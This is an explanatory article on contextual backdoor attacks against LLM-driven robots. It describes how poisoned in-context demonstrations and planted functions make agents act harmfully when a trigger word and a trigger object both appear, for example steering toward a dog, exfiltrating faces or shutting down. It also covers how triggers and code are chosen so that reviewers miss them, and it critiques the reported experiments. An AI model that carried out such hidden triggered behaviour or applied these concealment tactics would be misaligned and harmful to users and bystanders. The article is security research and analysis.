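# Backdoor attacks on LLM-controlled robots through poisoned in-context examples

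## Robots programmed by example, in-context learning and backdoors

A backdoor attack on an LLM-controlled robot plants hidden behaviour in the system that writes the robot's programs, a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that produces text, and in many designs it learns its task from a few worked examples included with each request. An attacker who alters some of those examples can make the robot behave normally until a chosen word appears in an instruction or a chosen object comes into view, and then do what the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't change the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training.

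Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) designed an attack of this kind for robots in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* and named it the contextual backdoor attack. It combines work on robotics systems in which an LLM writes the robot's code with research on backdoors in neural networks, which began with image classifiers. The two lines of work had developed separately.

### From an instruction to a movement

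Programming a household robot by hand means writing out the steps of every chore in advance. A code-driven embodied agent, which is a robot or a simulated character in a virtual house, instead runs programs that an LLM writes on request. The user gives an instruction in plain language, the LLM responds with a short program, and the agent executes it.

Apart from its general training, the LLM has only the prompt, the text it receives, to work from. The prompt contains a description of the task, a handful of demonstrations and the new instruction. Each demonstration pairs an instruction with the program that fulfils it. In one demonstration from Liu and colleagues, the program for microwaving bread consists of five calls: `walk_to` takes the robot to the kitchen, `find_item` locates the microwave, `put_item_in` places the bread inside, and `switch_on` and `switch_off` operate the microwave.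 Below it is a new instruction, to pick up a delivery in the hallway, followed by a blank space where the LLM writes the program. Since the bread program begins with a `walk_to` call to a named room, the delivery program will very likely begin with a `walk_to` call to the hallway.

An interpreter then goes through the program line by line. Each call runs a routine already installed on the robot, such as navigation software for `walk_to` or an image-recognition network for `find_item`. The LLM writes only the names of these routines and the values in brackets. The code that determines what each routine does is stored elsewhere and need not appear in the prompt. Liu and colleagues write this process as $d = A[y, E]$, where the agent $A$ runs program $y$ in surroundings $E$, and $d$ is the resulting behaviour, so the same program can lead to different behaviour in a different room.

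Three systems from 2022 and 2023 serve as the standard examples, and Liu and colleagues used all three as targets.

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) gives the LLM a prompt that looks like a Python file. Import statements list the actions available to the robot, a list names the objects around it, and a few finished programs serve as demonstrations. An interpreter runs the resulting plan, either in the simulated household VirtualHome or on a real robot arm.

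*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has an LLM write code that builds a three-dimensional map of the space around a robot arm. The map has high values where the gripper should go, such as a drawer handle, and low values near things it should avoid, such as a vase. A motion planner turns the map into a path and recalculates it five times a second.

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) applied the idea to images. In this system, GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, writes programs that call face detectors, image classifiers and editing routines. The system doesn't control anything physical, but Liu and colleagues include it as an agent that reasons about images.

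The step from code to motion is clearest on ProgPrompt's real arm. Its program uses a single action, which takes the names of two objects as text and puts the first in or on the second. An object detector finds the matching regions in the camera image, a depth image turns those regions into points in space, and a separate pick-and-place routine works out the grasp and moves the arm. In the simulated household, the programs also contain assertions, which check that a condition holds before the next step. Such checks matter for tasks that use a microwave. The bread program printed by Liu and colleagues never opens the door, whereas ProgPrompt's salmon program first checks that the microwave is open and opens it if not.

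*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides LLM-controlled robots into a planning module, a translation module that turns the plan into machine commands, the hardware that executes them, and a feedback loop. A code-driven agent largely merges planning and translation, because the LLM's plan is already a program. This is convenient for the developer, but it also means that a flaw in the LLM's output can reach the motors unchanged.

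### In-context learning

In all three systems, the LLM learns the robot's chores from demonstrations in the prompt, without being trained on them. This ability is known as in-context learning. Gupta and Kembhavi illustrate it with translation. When GPT-3 receives two English greetings with their French equivalents, followed by "good evening" untranslated, it produces "bonsoir" without further training.

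For a robot, let $T$ be the task description, $(I_1, P_1), \dots, (I_n, P_n)$ the demonstrations, each an instruction with its program, and $x$ the new instruction. The LLM, $F$, gives every possible program $y$ a probability, and the output is the most probable one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} F\big(y \mid T, (I_1,P_1), \dots, (I_n,P_n), x\big)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the formula describes an output given the task description, the demonstrations and the new instruction. It is an idealisation, because finding the true maximum would require scoring every possible text. Real systems use approximate search instead, as Singh and colleagues point out.

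In-context learning leaves $F$ unchanged. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) distinguishes it from few-shot learning in the older sense, where a few examples do change the model's parameters. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) states the goal more abstractly. An unknown function links inputs to outputs, the prompt contains samples of that function, and the model should return roughly what the function would return for the new input. Under this definition, the function need not be the one the developer had in mind. If some of the examples follow an extra rule, such as one that applies only when the instruction contains a certain word, a model that fits the examples well will fit that rule too.

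The prompts contain few examples. Singh and colleagues tried between one and seven example programs and found little difference with two or more. They settled on three, which put away a wine glass, throw out a lime and wash a mug. VoxPoser's prompts contain 5 to 20 examples. For one of their question-answering tasks, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote 31 programs by hand and gave GPT-3 a random selection each time.

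The details of these few examples affect the output. With the full ProgPrompt examples, GPT-3 completed 34% of household tasks in simulation. When Singh and colleagues removed the explanatory comments and assertions from the example programs, the figure fell to 18%, and when they used a prompt written in ordinary English instead of code, it fell to zero. They ran only ten tasks, five times each, and GPT-3 is several generations old, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but performance fell this far when only the prompt changed and the model's weights stayed the same.

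### Backdoors, bugs and jailbreaks

The classic backdoor is in an image classifier. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network and then checks its accuracy on images the firm has never had. A dishonest firm wants to pass that check and still control what the network does later. It adds a small mark, called the trigger, to copies of some training images, gives the copies a false label, and trains the network on them together with the original images. The network learns to classify ordinary images accurately and to give marked images the false label. The customer's check misses the backdoor because none of the customer's images carries the mark.

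Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, one for each pairing of a true digit with a false one, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network mislabelled nearly every marked digit as intended. They then tried traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

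Gu and colleagues compare a backdoored image classifier to two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects only the trigger, joined by a final layer that overrides the first whenever the second detects the trigger. The attacker cannot add a second network because the customer specifies the design, but training on poisoned data can build the same function into the weights of the one network.

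An in-context backdoor poisons some of the demonstrations in the prompt so that they follow the attacker's rule. The other demonstrations are normal, and the model's weights don't change. In the robot version, the rule has two triggers. A textual trigger, which is a word in the user's instruction, leads the LLM to write a defective program. A visual trigger, which is an object in the robot's surroundings, then makes that program misbehave.

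A backdoor differs from an ordinary bug because its designer chooses the condition that triggers the failure, and picks one that normal testing is unlikely to meet. Nobody planned the bug in the bread program that leaves out the microwave door, and the first real test will probably expose it. Gu and colleagues draw a similar line between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool an honestly trained network. They liken adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious models.

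A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safety training tells it to refuse, usually through a cleverly worded request. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) showed that robots are vulnerable to jailbreaks as well as chatbots. Jailbreaking a robot has an added difficulty, because the model must produce commands that the robot can carry out. Huang and colleagues report in their survey that many older jailbreak methods fail at this point. Jailbreaks differ from backdoors mostly in timing. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) notes that a jailbreak needs adversarial interaction while the robot is in use. An attacker who plants a backdoor can have finished long before then. The person who says the trigger word may be the robot's owner asking for something harmless, so the request contains nothing for safety training to catch.

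### Four measures

Studies of in-context backdoors report how much of the prompt the attacker poisoned, how often the attack works, and how much normal behaviour remains. As an invented example, suppose a household robot's prompt contains eight demonstrations, four of them poisoned. Testers run 40 trials with both triggers present and 50 ordinary tasks with neither. Before the poisoning, the robot completed 45 of those 50 tasks.

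| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned demonstrations as a share of all demonstrations in the prompt | 4 of 8, or 0.5 |
| Attack success rate | Triggered trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| False attack rate | Instructions without a textual trigger that still yield a defective program | 5 of 50, or 10% |
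| Clean accuracy | Ordinary tasks the robot completes with no trigger present | 44 of 50, or 88% |

Clean accuracy fell by only two points here, from 90% to 88%, even though one program in ten was defective, because a defective program can still complete the chore when the trigger object is absent. A tester who only watches the robot could therefore miss the problem, so the false attack rate, which Liu and colleagues call False-ASR, should be reported separately, as it measures how many programs are defective. An attacker wants this rate to be low, because if the LLM writes the defect into every program, the textual trigger no longer controls whether the defect appears, and anyone who reads a few programs has a good chance of finding it.

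Clean accuracy is also measured differently in different systems. For ProgPrompt it covers the success rate (the share of runs that achieve every goal of the task), executability (the share of planned actions that the agent can perform in its surroundings) and goal conditions recall (the share of the required changes that the run brings about). A robot that puts the salmon in the microwave but never switches the microwave on would score on executability and goal conditions recall but fail on success rate.

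Attack success rates from different kinds of study should be compared with care. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) studied text classification in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They counted only texts that did not already belong to the attacker's target category, and an attack succeeded if the model printed the wrong label. A given success rate is harder to reach with a robot, because the LLM has to write the defective program, the program has to run, and the visual trigger has to set it off.

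### From prompts to robots

Work on in-context backdoors started in 2023. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, contains one of the earliest tests. The models had to classify sentences as positive or negative, and in one setup 8 of the 16 demonstrations contained a trigger and were labelled "positive" whatever their content. A month later, *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied a related attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model to put the backdoor in its weights. The backdoor then has to work whatever demonstrations the user later writes.

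Two papers from January 2024 described backdoor attacks that don't require fine-tuning. *BadChain* (2024) poisoned demonstrations that spell out their reasoning step by step, without access to the model's training data or parameters. Zhao and colleagues showed that poisoned demonstrations could even keep their correct labels, so someone checking the examples for wrong answers would find none.

All of this work concerned text. In August 2024, Liu and colleagues applied the method to code-driven embodied agents, to their knowledge for the first time. The poisoned output in this case is a program that a machine then runs.

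## How the contextual backdoor attack works

The attack requires an LLM to learn, from a handful of examples, to write a defective program only when the attacker wants one. Liu and colleagues set three requirements. First, an instruction without a trigger word must still produce a correct program. Second, the triggers and the defects must be hard to notice. Third, when the triggers are present, the robot must perform the specific action the attacker chose, which is a stricter requirement than making it fail.

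### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker treats the LLM as a black box, meaning they can query the model but cannot see or change its weights. Liu and colleagues make this assumption because retraining a large model costs too much for most attackers and many models are available only through an online interface. The attacker therefore targets the prompt.

Liu and colleagues began with a pool of 100 demonstrations, which they wrote by hand, and poisoned 50 of them. To poison a demonstration, they added a trigger word to its instruction and a defect to its program. In the notation used earlier for in-context learning, the LLM then computes

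$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} F\big(y \mid T, (I_1,P_1), \dots, (\phi_t(I_j,\delta_t),\ \eta(P_j)), \dots, (I_k,P_k), x\big)$$

This formula differs from the ordinary one only in the middle pair, where the function $\phi_t$ inserts the trigger word $\delta_t$ into the instruction $I_j$ and $\eta$ turns the correct program $P_j$ into a defective one. The new instruction $x$ comes from the user, and the attacker does not alter it.

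Besides the prompt, the attacker has access to the robot's surroundings and its software. The attacker can place objects where the robot works, for instance beside a road. Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker wraps the harmful code in a function with an innocent name and a plausible description, and installs it on the robot, perhaps during a regular system update. The defect in the LLM's program is then usually just a call to this function.

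"Black-box" therefore refers mainly to the attacker's view of the LLM, not of the robot. Huang and colleagues instead define the term for the whole system. Their black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can only speak or type to the robot as a user would. Their gray-box attacker knows some of the components, such as which LLM does the planning and how to call it, but cannot reach the low-level controllers. The contextual backdoor attacker resembles the gray-box one but can also install code.

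### Refining the poisoned demonstrations

Liu and colleagues found that poisoned demonstrations drawn at random from the pool make a weak attack, so they improve the demonstrations with a search that uses LLMs in four roles. The target LLM writes programs, as it would for the robot, and a judge LLM scores them. One modifier LLM rewrites the target's prompt, and another rewrites the judge's.

Each round goes as follows:

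1. The procedure draws eight demonstrations from the pool, either all poisoned or all clean, and puts them in the target's prompt.
2. The target receives a test instruction, with or without a trigger word, and writes a program for it.
3. The judge receives the instruction and the program and scores the pair.
4. The procedure computes a loss, a number that measures how the contest between target and judge stands.
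5. The two modifiers receive the loss and rewrite their prompts, which go into the next round.

Liu and colleagues ran 20 rounds. At one call to each of the four roles per round, that is 80 calls, which cost very little compared with training a model. They used GPT-3.5-turbo for both modifiers and, in the main experiments, for the target. The judge was Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model.

The loss comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 design in which one neural network produces forgeries while another learns to tell them from genuine data. Liu and colleagues keep the contest but let it change prompts where the original changed weights:

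$$\min_{P_G}\ \max_{P_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\log D(P_D,x,y)+\log\big(1-D(x,F(P_G,x))\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_G$ is the target's whole prompt (the task description and the demonstrations), and $P_D$ is the judge's whole prompt, whereas $P$ without a subscript stood for a single program earlier. $p_{\text{data}}$ is the pool of demonstrations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over instruction-program pairs $(x,y)$ drawn from it. $D$ is the judge's score for a pair, between 0 and 1, and $F(P_G,x)$ is the program that the target writes for instruction $x$.

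The first logarithm is near zero when the judge scores a pair from the pool high, and the second is near zero when the judge scores the target's own program low. A judge that distinguishes the two well makes the total large, so the judge's modifier rewrites $P_D$ to increase the total. The target's modifier can affect only the second logarithm. It rewrites $P_G$ so that the target's programs score high, which lowers the total.

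Suppose the judge gives a pool pair 0.9 and the target's program 0.2. The total is then $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8$, or about −0.33. A better set of demonstrations might raise the program's score to 0.7, which lowers the total to about −1.31. If the judge's modifier then sharpens the scoring instructions and the program's score drops to 0.4, the total rises to about −0.62, and the target's modifier has to satisfy a stricter judge.

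The backdoor comes from the pool of demonstrations, not from a term in the formula. Half of the demonstrations contain a trigger word and a defect, and the other half contain neither. For its programs to match the pool, the target has to write the defect when a trigger word is present and leave it out otherwise. Liu and colleagues say they therefore needed no separate objective to keep clean programs clean, since the modifier receives only one kind of demonstration in each round and can improve the poisoned and clean ones in turn.

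The labels in the judge's prompt fit this account poorly. The prompt contains its own demonstrations, labeled 1 if clean and 0 if poisoned. If the judge took a high score to mean "clean", a modifier that raised the target's score would steer the target away from the defect. Liu and colleagues also describe the judge as evaluating the quality of the malicious program, which suggests that a high score means a good program of its kind. The procedure makes sense only if scores have this second meaning.

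Ordinary optimisation methods adjust numbers in small steps that follow the slope of the loss. This doesn't work on words, because there is no small step from "slowly" to "carefully". Liu and colleagues instead use chain-of-thought prompting, which has the modifiers write out their reasoning before they edit. A modifier first identifies the words that make an example look unnatural and explains why. It then writes variants with different subjects, objects, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and explains why each change should move the loss in the right direction.

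The modifiers may change only the task descriptions and the instructions in the demonstrations. The example programs stay fixed, because an LLM that edited them might add faults the attacker didn't intend. The search therefore improves only the wording around the harmful code, presumably so that the target connects the defect with the trigger word and with nothing else in the sentence.

The finished prompt mixes both kinds of demonstration. By default it holds eight, four of them poisoned.

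### A trigger word and a trigger object

The textual triggers, which make the LLM write a defective program, are everyday words that suit the robot's work. Liu and colleagues use "slowly" for a vehicle, "put" for a household robot and colour names for an image-editing agent. Since a user might never say one particular word, the researchers expand it to a set of words with similar meanings, such as "slowly", "gradually", "carefully" and "tardily". They choose the set by measuring distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, because words with similar meanings tend to have embeddings close together.

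Earlier attacks on code-writing models often used triggers that no user would type. One that Liu and colleagues adapted for comparison relies on special tokens such as "cl" and "tp", which someone has to insert into the input. When the trigger is "slowly", the user supplies it unprompted.

An everyday trigger word makes the attack easier to detect, however, because it leads to more defective programs that someone could notice. The household set consists of "put", "give" and "set", and the commands that Liu and colleagues test include putting a book back on a shelf and asking for a banana. A real household robot would receive commands with such words all day. In that setting, the textual trigger does little to limit how often defective programs are generated, so the attack depends on the visual trigger to stay hidden.

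The planted function uses the robot's own object detector to look for a visual trigger, such as a dog, and activates the defect if it finds one. Because the function looks for a category by name, any dog can set it off, and the attacker doesn't have to reproduce an exact image. The attack needs the robot's vision to work normally, whereas the yellow square in the BadNets experiments caused the image classifier itself to make mistakes.

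Liu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a vehicle told to "go forward slowly and stop before the bus". The LLM writes a short loop that calls `slow_down` until the camera sees a bus, then stops the vehicle. A reader would expect a call to `slow_down` because the user asked to go slowly, so the trigger word makes the suspicious call look innocent.

The harmful code is in `slow_down`, which the attacker wrote. On each pass through the loop, it moves the vehicle forward slowly and then checks the camera image for a dog. If it finds one, it turns the vehicle towards the dog and drives at 200 times the previous speed setting.

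| Instruction | Dog in view? | Program the LLM writes | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go forward slowly and stop before the bus" | Yes | Calls the planted function | Turns towards the dog and accelerates |
| "Go forward slowly and stop before the bus" | No | Calls the planted function | Creeps forward and stops before the bus |
| "Go forward and stop before the bus" | Yes | Calls only ordinary routines | Drives forward and stops before the bus |
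| "Go forward and stop before the bus" | No | Calls only ordinary routines | Drives forward and stops before the bus |

If the instruction contains "slowly" but no dog appears, the defective program would pass a road test. The loop ends when the bus comes into view, and the program then stops calling the planted function, so a dog that appears later has no effect.

The table shows what happens when the attack works as designed. Huang and colleagues write that neither trigger is enough alone, but the LLM sometimes writes the defect without a trigger word, and a dog in view is then enough to trigger it. The false attack rate measures how often the LLM writes the defect without a trigger word.

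### Five kinds of harm

An attacker can pursue different goals by changing what the planted function does. Liu and colleagues describe five, chosen to cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally protects.

In malicious behaviour, as in the bus example, the robot carries out a physical action the attacker chose. Most of the experiments test this behaviour.

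An attack on availability makes the agent slow or unusable. In one example, a user asks an image-editing agent to replace a woman's face with a winking emoji. The program does so, but it also runs Stable Diffusion, an image generator that needs a lot of computing power, in the background to create an irrelevant picture. The user gets the right result late, and whoever runs the agent pays for the extra computation.

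A shutdown attack switches the agent off. On a vehicle, the defective program disables the motors, so later commands have no effect. Liu and colleagues contrast this with chatbots, where an attacker can end a conversation by getting the model to produce the marker that closes its reply. To stop a robot, the program has to reach the robot's control system.

Biased-content attacks target agents that produce images for people. For example, when a user asks the agent to colour the important people in a photograph orange, a tampered selection routine treats only the white people as important and leaves out the Black people.

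Privacy theft uses the robot's camera. Given the command "turn left and slowly stop in the parking lot", the program parks the vehicle and saves a final camera image, which looks like a routine record of where the vehicle stopped. The planted function checks the image for faces and, if it finds any, sends the image to the attacker's server. The visual trigger is a human face, so the attacker doesn't have to place anything at the scene.

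The visual trigger matters more in some of the five attacks than in others. A face or a dog can appear without the attacker's help. The code that Liu and colleagues print for the background image generation attack runs without checking for any object. Apart from people's tendency to tolerate slow software, only the trigger word protects that attack against early discovery.

### How much depends on the planted function

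Liu and colleagues say their method needs only poisoned demonstrations, removing the need for "manual program contamination or agent manipulation". A few paragraphs later, they contradict this by describing how the attacker installs the planted function on the agent. The experiments match the second description. In the attacks on all three systems described earlier, the harmful behavior is in a routine on the agent, and the LLM's program only calls it.

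A test with human reviewers confirms that the harm is in the planted function, not in the code the LLM writes. Five Python developers flagged none of 20 defective programs when they could not see the planted function's code. When they could see all the code, they caught 65%.

An attacker who can install code on a robot may not need the LLM. They could put the check for a dog into the robot's ordinary driving routine, where it would run in every program, whatever the prompt contained. Poisoning the demonstrations must therefore give this attacker some further advantage, and there are two plausible ones.

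Poisoned demonstrations can make the harm depend on the user's words. A driving routine receives a speed or a direction and normally has no access to the instruction behind it. The LLM does read the instruction, and the demonstrations lead it to include a particular call in the program only when the instruction contains a trigger word. The attack then requires both the word and the trigger object. This helps the attacker if the object is common, because a dog that wanders past during testing will usually not set off the attack unless the instruction also contained the word. The added condition matters little if the object is rare and the attacker places it deliberately.

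Poisoned demonstrations can also lead the LLM to use a new routine. Many software systems let outsiders add components but not alter existing ones. If an attacker can add a skill to a robot but can't edit its driving routine, no program calls the harmful function until poisoned demonstrations teach the LLM to call it. Demonstrations ordinarily accompany a new skill, since the LLM has to learn what the skill is for. The attack makes the most sense in this setting, which fits the remark by Liu and colleagues that the attacker presents the function to users with a plausible description.

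Both advantages disappear if the attacker alters a routine that correct programs already use. In the biased-content attack, Liu and colleagues modify the image agent's selection routine, which their emoji example also uses as an ordinary step to pick out the woman's face. A program that calls this routine for legitimate reasons would run the tampered version whether or not the trigger word is present. The textual trigger matters only if clean programs have some other way to do the same job.

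The shutdown attack comes closest to working through the prompt alone. The small test vehicle that Liu and colleagues used has a built-in command for disabling its motors, so the LLM can cause the harm by calling the manufacturer's own software. The check for the trigger object still has to appear somewhere, either in the visible program or in a planted function. The other attacks don't logically require a planted function, since an LLM could in principle write them out in full, with both the check and the harmful action visible in the program. The attacker would then need no access to the robot's software, but would lose the concealment that kept reviewers from detecting the attack.

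Huang and colleagues rank poisoned demonstrations as the most accessible way to put a backdoor in an LLM-driven robot, with minimal effort during ordinary use. That is fair for the prompt, but it leaves out the work of getting code onto the machine. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a separate group at Wuhan University, classifies attacks by the first boundary that the attacker crosses. Poisoned demonstrations enter through the robot's context and memory. A directly modified robot skill enters through the action interface, the layer of code and tools that carries out the plan. By that rule, the contextual backdoor attack has two entry points, and a defender who closes either one can stop the version that Liu and colleagues tested on the three systems.

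According to Aishan Liu's *Selected Publications* page, a journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025 under the slightly different title *Compromising LLM Driven Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit the reasoning of LLMs, cites the journal version and describes the same design as the 2024 version: a few poisoned examples, a black-box LLM, a judge and a modifier that refine the examples, and a textual and a visual trigger. The threat model appears unchanged on those points. The survey's description doesn't mention the planted function, so it's unclear from the survey whether the journal version still relies on one.

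### What an "infected model" can be

Liu and colleagues describe two ways an "infected" LLM, as they often call it, can reach its victims. The attacker can infect a model online through its public interface, or download a model, insert the backdoor, and release the result on a website that resembles the original, where some users will download it by mistake.

Poisoned demonstrations alone cannot plant a backdoor in a released model file or spread through an online model to other customers. In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so a file released after such an "infection" would be identical to the original. The attacker would have to distribute the demonstrations separately from the weights, in a package that also contained a prompt template or the robot's software. If one customer of an online model sends it poisoned demonstrations, they affect only the replies to that customer,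 because other customers' prompts don't contain them.

The download scenario has another weakness, which is that an attacker who holds a copy of the weights can fine-tune a backdoor into the model itself and then has no demonstrations to hide. The remaining argument for using the prompt is convenience. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) makes that argument about a related attack, which hides the backdoor in written instructions. Training a backdoor takes time and computing power, and the result suits only one task, whereas an attacker can write a new prompt for each task.

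The same paper describes an arrangement in which the term "infection" makes sense. A company customises someone else's LLM by writing a prompt for it, much as users of OpenAI's GPTs do, and sells access to the customised version. It keeps the prompt secret to protect its intellectual property. Customers connect the service to their own applications and see only their requests and the responses. Although the company does not control the underlying model, it has complete control over the text the model receives before each customer's request.

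For a robot, the service would receive a command such as "go forward slowly and stop before the bus", add its hidden task description and demonstrations, send everything to the LLM and return the program. The robot's owner can't distinguish the service from the model, so the model appears to be infected. Liu and colleagues also assume that users don't know about the pool of demonstrations the attacker has inserted. The company that trained the LLM has done nothing wrong, and its model would write clean programs for anyone who used it through a different service.

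Whoever runs a hosted service still has to get the planted function onto the robot. The most plausible attacker is therefore a supplier that provides both the planning service and software for the robot, or an intruder who has broken into such a supplier's systems. A firm that sells an add-on skill with the examples that teach the LLM to use it could also deliver both the poisoned examples and the planted function.

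The word "infected" can also mislead people about the remedy. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other embodied systems, lists contextual backdoors as involving no change to the weights. Replacing or retraining the model would therefore be the wrong repair, because a new model given the same demonstrations could learn the same rule. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about poisoned records in an agent's memory, which persist only because the surrounding system stores and retrieves them, and which can be removed by clearing the store. An owner who controls the prompt can likewise delete the demonstrations, but a customer of a hosted service can't and would have to change suppliers. In both cases the planted function stays on the robot until someone uninstalls it, and any later program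 that calls it will run the attacker's code.

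## Experiments on simulated agents and real vehicles

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on the three simulated systems described earlier, a small laboratory vehicle and a full-size vehicle chassis. In every test, they had already poisoned the prompt and installed the planted function. The success rates therefore measure how often the attack works once both are in place, not how hard it is to poison the prompt or install the function.

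### Results in simulation

In the simulations, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the programs from eight demonstrations, four of them poisoned. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results.

For ProgPrompt, the textual triggers were "put", "give" and "set", and the visual trigger was a blue mobile phone on a coffee table in the virtual house. The planted function was named `enter`, which suggests only walking into a room. When the attack worked, a character that was supposed to fetch a banana threw the phone into the garbage can.

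The VoxPoser tests used a simulated robot arm and 13 kinds of task. The trigger words were "yellow", "red" and "orange", and the trigger object was a "helmet dog". The planted function, `generate_map`, altered the map that guides the gripper, so the arm reached for the wrong object. One illustration shows a variant with a different object, in which the arm is supposed to throw away some rubbish near a red tomato but throws away the tomato instead.

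Visual Programming covers four tasks: judging whether a statement about a pair of images is true (NLVR), answering a question about a single image (GQA), editing images, and tagging the people or objects in them. The trigger words were the same three colours, and the planted function was `HOI`, short for human-object interaction. On NLVR and GQA, the attack succeeded if the agent answered "dog". On the other two tasks, it succeeded if the agent edited or tagged a dog instead of what the user had asked for. Any user would notice "dog" as the answer to a yes-or-no question, so these tasks measure the attacker's control over the output, not how well the attack stays hidden.

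| Agent and task | Attack success rate | False attack rate | Clean accuracy without and with the attack | Best baseline's success rate | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, household tasks | 82.5% | 7.5% | 18% and 16% | 70.0% (perplexity-based) | 12.5 |
| VoxPoser, robot arm | 83.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% and 63.3% | 66.7% (ICLAttack) | 16.6 |
| Visual Programming, NLVR | 90.5% | 9.5% | 62.4% and 61.9% | 67.2% (ICLAttack) | 23.3 |
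| Visual Programming, GQA | 86.6% | 7.1% | 50.5% and 48.8% | 70.1% (ICLAttack) | 16.5 |
| Visual Programming, image editing | 87.0% | 10.9% | 66.4% and 63.0% | 65.2% (perplexity-based) | 21.8 |
| Visual Programming, tagging | 92.5% | 9.4% | 77.6% and 76.8% | 68.3% (ICLAttack) | 24.2 |

The baselines are three older methods that Liu and colleagues adapted to these agents. Multi-target, the attack with special tokens mentioned earlier, originally poisoned the training data of code-writing models. ICLAttack, by Zhao and colleagues, came from text classification. The perplexity-based method comes from work on choosing good demonstrations. It estimates how much each demonstration influences the model's output, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. Because none of these methods was designed for this task, the leads in the table are probably larger than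 they would be against a purpose-built method.

Liu and colleagues overstate two of these leads in their text. They report a lead of 36.6 points for VoxPoser, but that is the gap to the perplexity-based method. ICLAttack did better than that method and trailed by only 16.6 points. They also report a lead of at least 21.8 points on the Visual Programming tasks, but the lead on GQA was 16.5 points.

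The bigger difference from ICLAttack is how much the trigger word controls the attack. On the tagging task, ICLAttack succeeded in 68.3% of triggered trials, but the LLM also wrote the defect for 59.8% of instructions without the trigger word (the false attack rate), so the word made little difference. The contextual backdoor attack had a success rate of 92.5% and a false attack rate of 9.4%. The comparison is rough because the success rate is based on the agent's behaviour and the false attack rate on programs, but the pattern holds on all six tests. Multi-target had almost no effect, with success rates from 5.0% to 13.7% that were lower than its false attack rates on ProgPrompt and NLVR.

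Liu and colleagues describe `generate_map` as a regular operation in VoxPoser. If correct programs also called the attack's tampered version, the false attack rate would be close to 100%. It was 6.7%, so clean programs must have built their maps in some other way.

Liu and colleagues don't give the number of simulated trials in their main text, but we can estimate it from the percentages. Every attack figure for ProgPrompt is a multiple of 2.5, which fits 40 trials, and the VoxPoser figures fit 30. If those counts are right, the contextual backdoor attack succeeded in 33 of 40 trials on ProgPrompt and the best baseline in 28, with 95% intervals of about 67% to 93% and 53% to 83%. On VoxPoser, the attack succeeded in 25 of 30 trials and the best baseline in 20. The intervals overlap widely in both cases, so neither test alone would establish the attack's lead. The better evidence is that it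 came first on all six tests.

#### Clean accuracy

The clean accuracy figures are less reliable than the attack figures. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack does little harm to normal performance because accuracy on the Visual Programming tasks changed by what they report as no more than 3 points, although the change for image editing was 3.4. That conclusion requires a fair measurement of the same system without the attack, and there is reason to doubt that they made one.

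All seven no-attack figures for ProgPrompt and Visual Programming exactly match results from the original tests of those systems. ProgPrompt's scores of 18% for success rate, 68% for executability and 42% for goal conditions recall are those of GPT-3 in the test without comments and assertions described earlier. The figures for NLVR and GQA match those that Visual Programming reached by majority vote over five runs of GPT-3, with 16 and 24 demonstrations per run. The figures for image editing and tagging match those from a second attempt, after the developers had reworded instructions in response to the system's mistakes.

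Seven matching figures are very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as Liu and colleagues used another LLM and built their own test sets for image editing and tagging. They most likely took the figures from the earlier publications. If so, the small drops in the table mix the effect of the poison with the effects of a different model, a different number of demonstrations and, on two tasks, different images. GPT-3.5-turbo might have scored higher than GPT-3 with clean demonstrations, in which case the poison did more damage than the table shows. The VoxPoser figures do look directly comparable, and with 30 trials, their fall from 66.7% to 63.3% is one more failed task.

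Another limitation of the ProgPrompt result is that the agent completed only 18% of its household tasks without the attack and 16% with it. It was about five times as likely to do what the attacker wanted as what the user asked, because a chore such as washing a plate takes many steps, all of which the LLM has to get right, whereas the attack needs only one call to a finished routine. People would closely watch or stop using a robot that failed four chores out of five. Although the test shows that the attack can control such an agent, it therefore can't establish whether the attack would go unnoticed in one that worked.

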